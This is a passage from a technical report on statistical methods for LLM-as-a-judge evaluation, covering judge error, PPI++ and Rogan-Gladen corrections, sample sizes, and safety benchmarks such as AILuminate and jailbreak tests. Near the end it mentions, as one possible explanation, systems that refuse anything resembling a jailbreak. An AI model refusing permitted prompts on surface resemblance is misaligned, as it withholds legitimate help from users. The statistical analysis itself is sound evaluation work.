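| Law, Mistral Large | 52.6% | 50.4% | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 32.8% | 29.7% | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
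| Engineering, Mistral Large | 33.6% | 25.9% | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 27.2% | 23.8% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

Every observed gap is smaller than the judge's error on either model, so a reader who applied the rule with e would have dismissed all eight gaps and avoided the false conclusions in biology and mathematics. But with judges this inaccurate, the rule excludes nearly every gap. In law, with Mistral Large, it would exclude any gap below 50 points.

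The shift in the gap also exceeded the limit e. Gemma 4 31B erred on only 14.4% of Qwen's answers but shifted the biology gap by 16.3 points, from +4.8 to −11.5. An evaluator with a shared gold set knows only the 14.4% figure and cannot tell that the error rate on Gemma 3's answers was more than twice as high.

Readers who applied the rule to the corrected gaps would have fared worse. Both corrected gaps in biology exceed the judge's error on Qwen, so these readers would have accepted a large lead for the wrong model. Under the stricter limit of twice that error, which is 35.8 points for Mistral Large and 28.8 for Gemma 4 31B, they would not have accepted either lead, though neither limit was designed for corrected scores.

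Some observed gaps are right by luck. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true rates were 33% and 31%. Each score was about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled in the gap. If the judge had had the same J of about 0.16 on both models, the true gap of 2.6 points would have shrunk to less than half a point.

### PPI++ step by step

PPI++ adjusts the gold set's true rate by a fraction, λ, of the change in the judge's pass rate:

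estimate = true rate in the gold set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test items − judge's pass rate on the gold set).

The bracket compares the judge with itself. If it passes fewer test items than gold answers, the test items were probably a little worse, and the estimate should come down. The weight λ sets how far. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the value that gives the smallest variance:

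λ = n / (n + m) × (share of right answers among those the judge passed − share among those it failed),

where n is the number of test items and m the number of gold answers. In Fiedler's experiment the first factor is two thirds.

For Gemma 3 in biology, 193 of 239 gold answers were right, or 80.8%. Of the answers that the judge, Mistral Large, passed, 82.8% were right, compared with 75.4% of those it failed. That gap is only about seven points, and λ is 0.05. The judge passed 72.8% of the gold answers and 69.9% of the test items. Multiplying this 2.9-point difference by λ lowers the estimate by about 0.1 of a point, to 80.6%.

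Qwen answered 163 items in the gold set correctly, or 68.2%. The judge's verdicts were far more informative here: 77.8% of the answers it passed were right, against 6.3% of those it failed, which makes λ 0.48. The judge's pass rate fell from 86.6% on the gold set to 82.6% on the test items, which lowers the estimate by 1.9 points, to 66.3%. The resulting gap between the two models is 14.3 points, which nearly matches the published 14.2.

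Because λ shrinks with J, PPI++ with a poor judge is about as precise as the gold labels alone, and it does not multiply the errors. With the same 478 biology labels, the Rogan-Gladen interval was 116 points wide and the PPI++ interval was 10.5 points wide. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports a similar ratio, about ten to one, in simulations of a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

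PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but it overstated Gemma 3's lead by about ten points, and three of its four intervals there missed the true gap. Fiedler attributes this to very poor judges, but the gold counts suggest that bad luck in the split also contributed. Gemma 3 answered 30 more of the 239 gold questions correctly than Qwen did, a lead of 12.6 points, while its lead on the test questions was only 4.8. A good judge would have detected and corrected much of the difference between those two leads. Mistral Large could not, so almost all of it remained in the result. In the other three subjects, all twelve PPI++ intervals contained the true gap.

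An evaluator might hope to combine this stability with the low cost of a shared gold set. Fiedler proves that this is impossible. Suppose the gold answers come from Qwen and the test items from Gemma 3. Under equal error rates, the difference between the judge's two pass rates is J times the difference between the models' true rates, so only a weight of

λ = 1 / J

recovers Gemma 3's true rate. Substituting it into the PPI++ formula yields the Rogan-Gladen estimate exactly. In biology the weight on the judge's verdicts for Gemma 3 would rise from 0.05 to 2.6. The lower variance of PPI++ therefore has to be paid for with labels on every model.

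### The difference in J as a warning sign

Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with an interval. In biology, the difference in J was −0.29 with Mistral Large (−0.46 to −0.13) and −0.35 with Gemma 4 31B (−0.51 to −0.19), which is a clear reason not to share the gold set between models.

He simulated two models with a true gap of five points and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. When J differed between the models by only 0.05, the shared correction's intervals contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and they did worse as J fell. He then held J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and poorer coverage than the uncorrected scores. PPI++ stayed close to 95% coverage throughout. He acknowledges that the simulations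 favoured model-specific methods because the gold answers always resembled the test items.

Fiedler calls a small difference in J necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction to be safe. Across the four subjects and two judges, the interval for the observed gap excluded the true gap in six of eight comparisons, and so did the interval after the shared correction. Yet the difference in J was clearly distinct from zero only in the two biology comparisons.

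Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed more differences in the judge's accuracy. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was clearly lower on Gemma 3, by 6 points (2 to 10). In engineering, its specificity was lower by 16 points (7 to 25), and the shared correction turned a true gap of 1.2 points into 20.8. In both cases the interval for the difference in J included zero. J adds the two rates, so it can hide a difference in either one, as it did for the two equally safe systems described by Chouldechova and colleagues. A shared correction would widen the false 14-point gap between those systems to 23 points.

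### When a gold set can be reused

A shared gold set works if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers are the same for every model. Lee and colleagues' case for the Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that these rates are the same in the gold set and the test items. They justify this by the common practice of using the same judge and prompt for both. Fiedler accepts that the correction is valid under this assumption, but disputes whether a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Lee and colleagues themselves say that answer length, style and prompt type could break the assumption.

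The experiments do not show how often a judge has the same error rates on different models. The simulations with different pass rates set the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. The Chatbot Arena tests support the correction, but they took each model's gold labels from its own comparisons and never used them to correct another model's score.

The evidence from real judges mostly favours checking first whether a judge is equally accurate on both models. Sensitivity or specificity clearly differed between the models in half of Fiedler's eight comparisons, and Li's results on coding agents showed that judges can be more likely to accept failures from stronger systems. On Chatbot Arena, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* estimated GPT-5.2's J as 0.46 when it judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5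 Flash. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 labels, so chance could explain much of that difference.

Fiedler's study covers one knowledge test, two small models and two judges, and a judge that can see a complete answer may treat models more evenly. The check he recommends requires labelled answers from both models, so sharing saves less labelling. Reusing a gold set for a new *judge* doesn't carry the same risk, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the same labelled answers.

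An evaluator can also tolerate a larger mismatch in error rates when the models are further apart. In mathematics, the mismatch biased the shared correction by about five points with either judge. That was enough to create a false lead between two practically tied models, but if Gemma 3 had truly led by 15 points, it would still have led after the correction. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 would have needed a true lead of more than 40 points to remain ahead after the correction.

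## How many test items and gold labels a comparison needs

With 478 gold labels in biology, Fiedler still overstated Gemma 3's lead by more than nine points. An evaluator can estimate in advance how many labels and test items a comparison needs. Suppose model A's true pass rate is 90% and model B's is 8, 5 or 2 points lower. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.92, so J is 0.84 and the judge errs on 8% of each model's answers. The evaluator tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The sample sizes for this example are this report's own calculations from standard formulas.

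### Test items when the judge errs alike on both models

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, it shrinks the gap but does not create one, and the evaluator can make up for the shrinkage with more prompts. When each model answers its own separately drawn prompts, the number needed per model is

n = 7.85 × (variance of A's results + variance of B's results) / (observed gap)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power (the match with this judge's J is a coincidence). The variance of a pass-or-fail result is the pass rate times the failure rate. For a five-point gap and perfect grading this gives

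7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² = 683.

The judge turns the true rates of 90% and 85% into observed rates of 83.6% and 79.4%, so the calculation becomes

7.85 × (0.836 × 0.164 + 0.794 × 0.206) / 0.042² = 1,338.

| True gap | Prompts per model, perfect judge | Prompts per model, this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 292 | 548 |
| 5 points | 683 | 1,338 |
| 2 points | 3,839 | 7,932 |

A judge that is right 92% of the time roughly doubles the number of prompts needed to detect the five-point gap between 90% and 85%. Part of the increase comes from the judge shrinking the measured gap, which means dividing the number of prompts by J² and adds 42%. The rest comes from the judge's mistakes pulling both pass rates towards 50%, where pass-or-fail results vary most. Two models at 50% and 45% are already near that point, so they need only about 42% more prompts per model, 2,217 instead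 of 1,562. With a judge that is right 97% of the time on both passing and failing responses, detecting the gap between 90% and 85% would take 890 prompts per model.

### Same prompts for both models

Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, so they can compare the models prompt by prompt. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance, because some prompts are hard for every model and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. The variance falls by twice the covariance between the two models' results.

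Suppose the models' true results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. In 1,000 prompts, A and B would then both pass about 819 and both fail about 69. A alone would pass 81 and B alone 31. The five-point gap comes entirely from those last 112 prompts. With perfect grading, pairing cuts the required number from 683 to 347, but with this judge it saves much less:

| True gap | Shared prompts, perfect judge | Shared prompts, this judge |
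|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 151 | 406 |
| 5 points | 347 | 1,002 |
| 2 points | 1,926 | 6,019 |

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes on A's answer and on B's answer to the same prompt are unrelated. Such mistakes lower the correlation between the observed results from 0.5 to 0.25, so pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by only a quarter instead of half. If the judge tends to misjudge certain prompts whichever model answers them, more of its mistakes cancel and pairing reduces the number further. At a correlation of 0.5, a set of 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, could detect a gap of about eight points with this judge.

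Miller illustrates pairing with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half. A variance of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. He uses 1/9 to estimate that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, whereas using 1/12 would give 727. Both numbers are only guides because the correlation depends on the models and the prompts, but an evaluator can estimate it from a pilot run.

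Collecting several answers to each prompt also helps, because a model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain is limited because repeated answers don't reduce the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers steadier. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn variation between attempts into variation between questions, which repetition can't remove.

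### Prompts that come in groups

The sample sizes above assume that prompts are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. If a model fails one prompt in a group, it is more likely to fail the others, so each additional prompt from the group adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

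Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. He compared the ordinary standard error with a clustered one, which adds up the products of the deviations within each group:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
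| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The square of the ratio is how many times more questions the benchmark needs for the same precision. DROP's 9,622 questions give about the same precision as 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 give about the same as 710. These ratios apply to a single model's score. In a paired comparison, the increase depends on how similar the *differences* between the models are within a group of questions, and it may be smaller.

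Safety tests create groups of related prompts when they wrap the same harmful request in several jailbreaks. Suppose each request appears in ten versions, and the differences between two models have a correlation of 0.2 across versions of the same request. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent prompts. Detecting the five-point gap would take about 2,800 prompts instead of 1,002, or 280 requests in ten versions each. New requests would add more information than more versions of the old ones.

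### The gold-label floor

Adding prompts is enough only if the judge makes similar errors on both models, and the evidence from Fiedler, Li and others gives little reason to assume that. Dorner and colleagues also reach the limit of 2e for a judge whose errors may differ between models. Because leading models often differ by a few points, Dorner and colleagues conclude that the judge would have to label more than 99% of every model's answers correctly. Otherwise, the evaluator needs gold labels for each model.

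PPI shows most simply how much uncertainty those labels leave. Score each gold answer +1 if the judge wrongly failed it, −1 if the judge wrongly passed it and 0 if the verdict was right. The average of these scores is the correction that PPI adds to the judge's pass rate. The square of a score is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average square is the judge error e, and the variance of the scores cannot exceed e. With m gold labels, the standard error of their average is therefore at most √(e/m). If each model has its own independently drawn gold set of m answers, the two variances add up, and

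standard error of the corrected gap ≤ √(2e/m).

Adding test items cannot reduce the standard error below a minimum set by the judge's error rate and the number of gold labels. With unlimited test items and a judge error of 8%, the 95% margin on the gap between two models is about 23 points with 12 gold labels per model, 8 points with 100 and 2.5 points with 1,000.

The eight-point limit in claude-evals would be about right for an evaluator who had 96 random gold labels from each model and knew nothing else about the judge's mistakes. With only 12 labels, the judge's error rate could be as high as 38.5%, and the margin would be 50 points.

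A true gap equal to the margin goes undetected about half the time, so 80% power takes roughly twice as many labels. The number per model for each method, still with unlimited test items, is:

| True gap | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI, using the bound above | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 292 | 256 | 197 | 135 |
| 5 points | 683 | 655 | 503 | 332 |
| 2 points | 3,839 | 4,094 | 3,140 | 1,978 |

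The figures for human labels alone are the same as those for a perfect judge with separate prompts, because human labellers do all the grading. The figures in the PPI column are slightly too high, since the judge's false failures outnumber its false passes and the variance is a little below e. The judge reduces the labelling by about half with PPI++, but by almost nothing with the Rogan-Gladen correction. For a two-point gap, an evaluator using that correction would do better without the judge.

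No evaluator has unlimited test items, but a moderate number achieves most of the saving. For the five-point gap, PPI++ allows these combinations:

| Gold labels per model | Further answers per model that only the judge marks |
|---|---|
| 683 | 0 |
| 500 | about 540 |
| 400 | about 1,660 |
| 350 | about 6,400 |
| 332 | unlimited |

Reducing the number of labels from 683 to 500 requires about three more judged answers for each label saved, while reducing it from 400 to 350 requires about 95. The best combination depends on what a human label costs relative to generating and judging an answer.

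Labelling both models' answers to the same prompts further reduces the number of labels needed. At a correlation of 0.5, human labels alone can detect the five-point gap with 347 per model instead of 683, which is almost as good as adding this judge to unpaired labels. Pairing and the judge together reduce the number to about 224, provided the weights on the judge's verdicts are chosen to estimate the gap between the models, rather than each model's score. Dorner and colleagues derive such weights but warn that the best weights change from one pair of models to the next. A model then gets a slightly different score in each comparison, and the results may not form a consistent ranking.

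### How much labelling a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variance in the true results that the verdicts predict. For pass-or-fail labels,

ρ² = J² × r(1 − r) / (p(1 − p)),

where r is the true pass rate and p the observed one. Dorner and colleagues prove that with m gold labels and any number of judged answers, no unbiased method can achieve more precision than m / (1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone. An unbiased method is one that is right on average whatever the judge's error rates. The proof covers methods that use only the labels and verdicts, without modelling which prompts are harder, and PPI++ reaches the limit.

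For model A, ρ² is 0.7056 × 0.09 / 0.1371 = 0.46, so one gold label with the judge's help is worth at most 1.86 labels without it. For model B, whose true pass rate is 85%, ρ² is 0.55 and the limit is 2.2 labels. The same judge would help less with a stronger model, and at a true pass rate of 99% the limit would be only 1.09 labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this relation into a planning formula. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge marks N answers in total, the number of human labels needed is

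N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

As the number of judged answers, N, grows, the number of human labels needed falls towards n*(1 − ρ²). In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 labels without the judge needs only 65 if the judge marks 2,000 answers and ρ² is 0.7. Judging more answers could not reduce this below 60. With a weak judge, extra verdicts save very few labels. If ρ² is 0.1 and the study would need 100 labels without the judge, doubling the judged answers from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels from 95 to 92.

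Kim also shows that when the judge predicts some kinds of answer better than others, the evaluator can save by labeling more of the kinds it predicts poorly. The saving over uniform sampling is about 13% when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but just over 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. All these plans need an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. A pilot as small as the claude-evals gold set could easily overestimate ρ², and the evaluator would then collect too few labels.

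### Why a judge rarely does better than halving the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the true pass rate of the model under test. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model fails 10 answers in 100 and the judge makes 10 mistakes. The judge's verdicts are most informative if it catches all 10 failures and wrongly fails 10 good answers. Even then, half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong, and ρ² is 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, which also gives 10 mistakes, ρ² would be 0.39 and each label would be worth 1.6.

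When the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model has failures, the factor is at most 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the model's failure rate. In the planned comparison, the judge errs on 8% of A's answers and A fails 10%, so ε is 0.8 and the limit is 2.5. The actual factor is 1.86, because this judge both passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. If a model's true pass rate were 90%, a judge that passed a random 90% of its answers would agree with the truth 82% of the time. The judge's pass rate would be correct on average, but its verdicts would carry no information about individual answers. The evaluator couldn't rely on that average either, because confirming it would take as many human labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

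Dorner and colleagues present the result as a problem for evaluating new models that may be better than any available judge. In that case, they assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, but they accept that larger savings are possible when judging is easier. The assumption may be wrong for safety tests, where recognising a dangerous answer can be much easier than resisting a jailbreak. However, whether the limit applies depends only on the judge's accuracy and the models' pass rate. If models pass a safety benchmark 98% of the time, the limit applies to a judge that is 97% accurate, even if its task seems easy.

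### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² on real data and calculated the largest possible saving for each judge and model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's answer instead of the official key. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

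The saving stayed below a factor of two for every model except Llama 2 7B, and was often well below two. This held even where the judge was somewhat better than the model, as when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B. Splitting the test into its 57 subjects changed little. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

A judge that reports probabilities instead of a single answer gives more information. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it assigned to the model's answer increased the saving in gold labels for every model tested. The saving factor was still below two for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was five percentage points below the judge's.

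On MT-Bench, experts chose the better of two chatbots' answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The researchers treated the experts' majority vote as the truth, left out ties and used only the first answer in each conversation. For the six models, from Llama 13B to GPT-4 itself, the factor sometimes came close to two but never reached it. The researchers report that earlier studies of PPI found similar limits, with gains that rarely exceeded 50% and always stayed below 100%.

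These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but newer models also pass more often, and the limit depends on how the judge's accuracy compares with the model's pass rate.

The MMLU tests also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can rank models. Using Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, as the key changed the order of the ten leading models considerably. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but made its mistakes at random kept the order almost intact. Real judges and models tend to get the same questions wrong, and when a better model answers one of those questions correctly, the judge marks it wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that in tests with two options, if every model is right wherever the judge is and also on some other questions, the judge ranks the models in reverse order.

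### A safety example with 100 labels

GLIDE is a software library for combining human labels with a judge's verdicts. Its *Case Study* applies these methods to R-Judge, a set of 568 records of AI agents carrying out tasks in areas such as programming, finance and web browsing. Human experts had labelled every record safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same records and gave each verdict a confidence score.

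The experts called 52.5% of the records unsafe and the judge 65.5%. The published rates and agreement statistics fit only one set of counts, which covers 566 records, presumably because the judge gave no usable verdict on the other two:

| | Judge marks "safe" | Judge marks "unsafe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 172 | 97 | 269 |
| Truly unsafe | 23 | 274 | 297 |
| Total | 195 | 371 | 566 |

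If a safe record counts as a pass, the judge's sensitivity is 0.64 and its specificity is 0.92. It mislabels 21% of records, mostly by marking safe ones as unsafe. The ordinary 90% interval around its unsafe rate runs from about 62% to 69%, so even the lower end is almost ten points above the true rate of 52.5%.

To test the corrections, GLIDE's developers hid all but 100 of the human labels and estimated the unsafe rate, then repeated this 1,000 times with a different set of 100. The intervals from human labels alone contained the true rate about as often as they should, as did those from PPI++ and two related methods. The methods that also used the judge produced narrower intervals.

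The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59, so ρ² is 0.35 and the limit is a factor of 1.54. With only 466 further verdicts available, PPI++ should make 100 labels worth about 140. The best method in the study divided the records by application area and drew more labels from the areas with the most uncertainty, which made 100 labels worth 157 on average. This exceeds the limit of 154 because dividing the records brings a gain even without a judge. GLIDE's developers also tried labelling more of the records on which the judge was least confident, and this did slightly better than PPI++.

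Making 100 labels as good as 157 is useful, but comparing two agents can still require more labels per agent than R-Judge has records. If the agents' records resembled these, with unsafe rates near 50% and the same judge, detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,570 human labels per agent without the judge and about 1,020 with PPI++ and unlimited judged records.

### What official guidance asks for

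Official documents recommend most of the steps in such a plan but let the evaluator choose the numbers. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The international document on automated evaluation, published later that year, still refers readers to the draft.

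Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two sources of variation named in the draft's section on analysing and reporting results. A model may answer the same item differently each time, and a different set of items would give a different score. Miller's formulas cover both sources, but neither is the judge's error. According to the comment, the draft also acknowledges that factors such as prompt format can shift results in ways the analysis does not capture, and it suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages. Readers could use the item-level results to carry out a paired comparison. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models.

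In AI 800-3, a separate report on statistics, NIST applies generalized linear mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each language model's capability and each question's difficulty. When their assumptions hold, they estimate performance on the wider population of similar questions with narrower intervals than a simple average gives.

The analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which an evaluator needs to know when planning a test. Language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and judgements of logical validity, but their results varied more between attempts on the logic questions. Repeated attempts would therefore help more there, while the table problems would benefit more from new questions. The three benchmarks have answer keys, so the analysis did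 not have to account for a judge's mistakes.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to covering judge error. It recommends human checks and power analysis, tells evaluators to check the judge for bias, and suggests considering several judges and prediction-powered inference. It does not say how many gold labels to collect, or that each model needs its own set.

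The document suggests that, as a starting point, evaluators tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items and keep 20–30% for the final test, though it adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more. This split prevents overfitting, but it leaves only about 250 of 1,000 prompts for the final test. With the judge from the planned comparison and both models answering the same prompts, the minimum detectable difference would rise from about 5 points to about 10.

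The Network also states that using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model "ensures that evaluators are comparing the outputs themselves". Using the same judge is sensible, but Fiedler's biology test showed that it doesn't ensure this.

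## Claims about rare failures

In the planned comparison, the models failed at least 10% of the time. Many models fail safety benchmarks far less often, and when failures are that rare, most of the answers a judge marks as failures may be good. This problem arises in AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, because it mainly tests chatbots that developers have already trained to be safe.

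*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on another 12,000 from the same pool. The judge is an ensemble of language models, some fine-tuned for the benchmark and others general-purpose models with special instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that the judge favours its own developer's systems. For the fine-tuning, three human raters labelled each sampled answer, and the majority determined the final label.

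MLCommons keeps the members of its judge ensemble and the rule for combining their verdicts secret. Otherwise a developer could use the ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the ensemble's errors, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They describe its rate of false alarms as high, but their account of the ensemble and the grades gives no figure. It says only that people check a small percentage of the answers.

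### Few missed failures, many false alarms

MLCommons designed the judge to minimise the false-safe rate, the share of failing answers it marks as safe (1 − q0). Ghosh and colleagues reason that when failures are rare, the judge must not miss the few that occur. Each model in the ensemble has an adjustable threshold for calling an answer unsafe. Lowering this threshold catches more failures but also flags more good answers, which raises the false-alarm rate (1 − q1).

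Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, and lowering its threshold raises these rates to 95% and 3%. If a model truly fails on 120 of 12,000 prompts, the lower threshold catches 6 more failures but adds about 119 false alarms. This may be a good trade for a filter that protects users, but it is a bad one for measuring how often the model fails.

Later versions have kept the priority of avoiding false-safe verdicts. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a draft jailbreak benchmark whose judge is an improved subset of the original ensemble, tuned with the same priority. MLCommons warns that this version's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model judges still tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. It also leaves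 one of its twelve attacks out of the numerical results because of a limitation in the judge.

### A twofold difference that looks small

If a model's true failure rate is f, the judge reports

observed failure rate = q0 × f + (1 − q1) × (1 − f).

Suppose one model truly fails 1.0% of the time and another 0.5%, and the judge has the original settings of 90% and 2% on both. On 12,000 prompts, it produces these counts on average:

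| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 120 | 60 |
| Failures that the judge flags | 108 | 54 |
| Good answers that the judge flags | 238 | 239 |
| All flagged answers | 346 | 293 |
| Observed failure rate | 2.88% | 2.44% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 69% | 82% |

The first model fails twice as often as the second, but its measured failure rate is only 1.18 times as high. False alarms add about two percentage points to both measured rates, which brings their ratio closer to 1 but cancels in the difference. The absolute gap shrinks much less, from 0.50 points to 0.44, because it is multiplied by J, which is 0.88.

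They also add noise. By the formula for separately drawn prompts in the previous section, a perfect judge would need about 4,700 prompts per model to detect this gap with 80% power. This judge needs about 21,000, more than AILuminate's official test contains.

The comparison is also very sensitive to differences in the false-alarm rate. If the judge flagged 2.44% of the second model's good answers instead of 2%, both models would have an observed failure rate of 2.88%. If it flagged 3%, the second model's observed rate would be 3.4%, and it would look worse than the first although it fails half as often. Differences in the catch rate matter much less. The share of the first model's failures that the judge catches would have to fall from 90% to 46% to make the observed rates equal.

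Half a point is small compared with the differences in HateBench, where the judge's error rate varied by tens of points between models.

The same problem can arise when an evaluator compares one system under two conditions. MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the pass rate on ordinary prompts minus the pass rate on the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues use the same judge for both to make the rates strictly comparable. But if the judge raises more false alarms on one set of answers than on the other, the gap changes even when the system's safety does not.

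Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems and found that the average failure rate rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack. These failures are not rare, partly because the team chose its 264 prompts after screening how systems responded to them. Three of the eight systems appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including the judge's behaviour, real robustness, failure to understand the rewritten prompts, and a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

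### Grades based on a ratio

AILuminate converts failure rates into five grades. An observed rate of at most 0.1% earns Excellent. The other grades depend on the ratio of the system's observed rate to that of a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse score of the two as the reference. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, from 0.5 to 1.5 Good, from 1.5 to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor.

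MLCommons uses the judge's two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each score, and the resulting band can cover several grades. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the high false-alarm rate matters much less for the grades because it raises the reference system's score too.

That argument would work for a difference between scores, but in a ratio the false alarms pull every system towards 1. Suppose the reference system truly fails 1.0% of the time and the judge has the error rates from the example, which are not AILuminate's own:

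| True failure rate | Grade with a perfect judge | Observed rate | Ratio to the reference's 2.88% | Grade with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.00% | 0.69 | Good |
| 0.4% | Very Good | 2.35% | 0.82 | Good |
| 2% | Fair | 3.76% | 1.31 | Good |
| 4% | Poor | 5.52% | 1.92 | Fair |

With this judge, every system with a true failure rate between 0% and 2.6% is graded Good. A flawless system could reach Very Good only if the reference system's true failure rate were at least 2.3%. A flawless system could not reach Excellent, because the judge would wrongly flag about 240 of its answers and the limit for that grade is 12.

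According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned Excellent for safety in that release or in version 1.0. Real failures may explain this, but a judge with a false-alarm rate above 0.1% would be enough to keep every system from earning that grade.

### When a test finds no failures

A report that a model never failed in n answers does not show that its failure rate is zero. The calculation for a faultless gold set applies here too, and for large n it gives a 95% upper limit on the true rate of about

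3 / n.

After 1,000 answers without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

This limit affects AILuminate's grades for single hazards, which are each based on 1,000 prompts. An Excellent grade requires a failure rate below 0.1%. Even with a perfect judge and no failures, establishing a rate that low takes about 3,000 answers.

An imperfect judge weakens the claim further because it may have missed failures. The chance that an answer both fails and gets flagged is q0 × f, so the upper limit becomes

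3 / (q0 × n).

If a judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.33% when the judge catches 90% of failures and 0.6% when it catches half. The evaluator also has to know q0, the share of failures the judge catches. The sycophancy judge in claude-evals caught all six failing gold answers, but this shows with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 61% of such failures. Using 61% in the formula raises the limit to 0.49%, and confidence in that limit falls to about 90% because either estimate could be wrong.

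If a judge flags nothing, its false-alarm rate on those answers must be very low. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 of 1,000 good answers and would almost never flag none. A judge that flags so little may also miss many failures. More often, "no failures found" means that people reviewed the flagged answers and decided that none was a failure. The limit of 3 / (q0 × n) still holds in that case if the reviewers were right.

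Having no observed failures also does not show that one model is safer than another. If one model has no failures in 1,000 answers and another has three, chance can easily explain the difference. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the second model has at least six failures.

### Labelling by verdict

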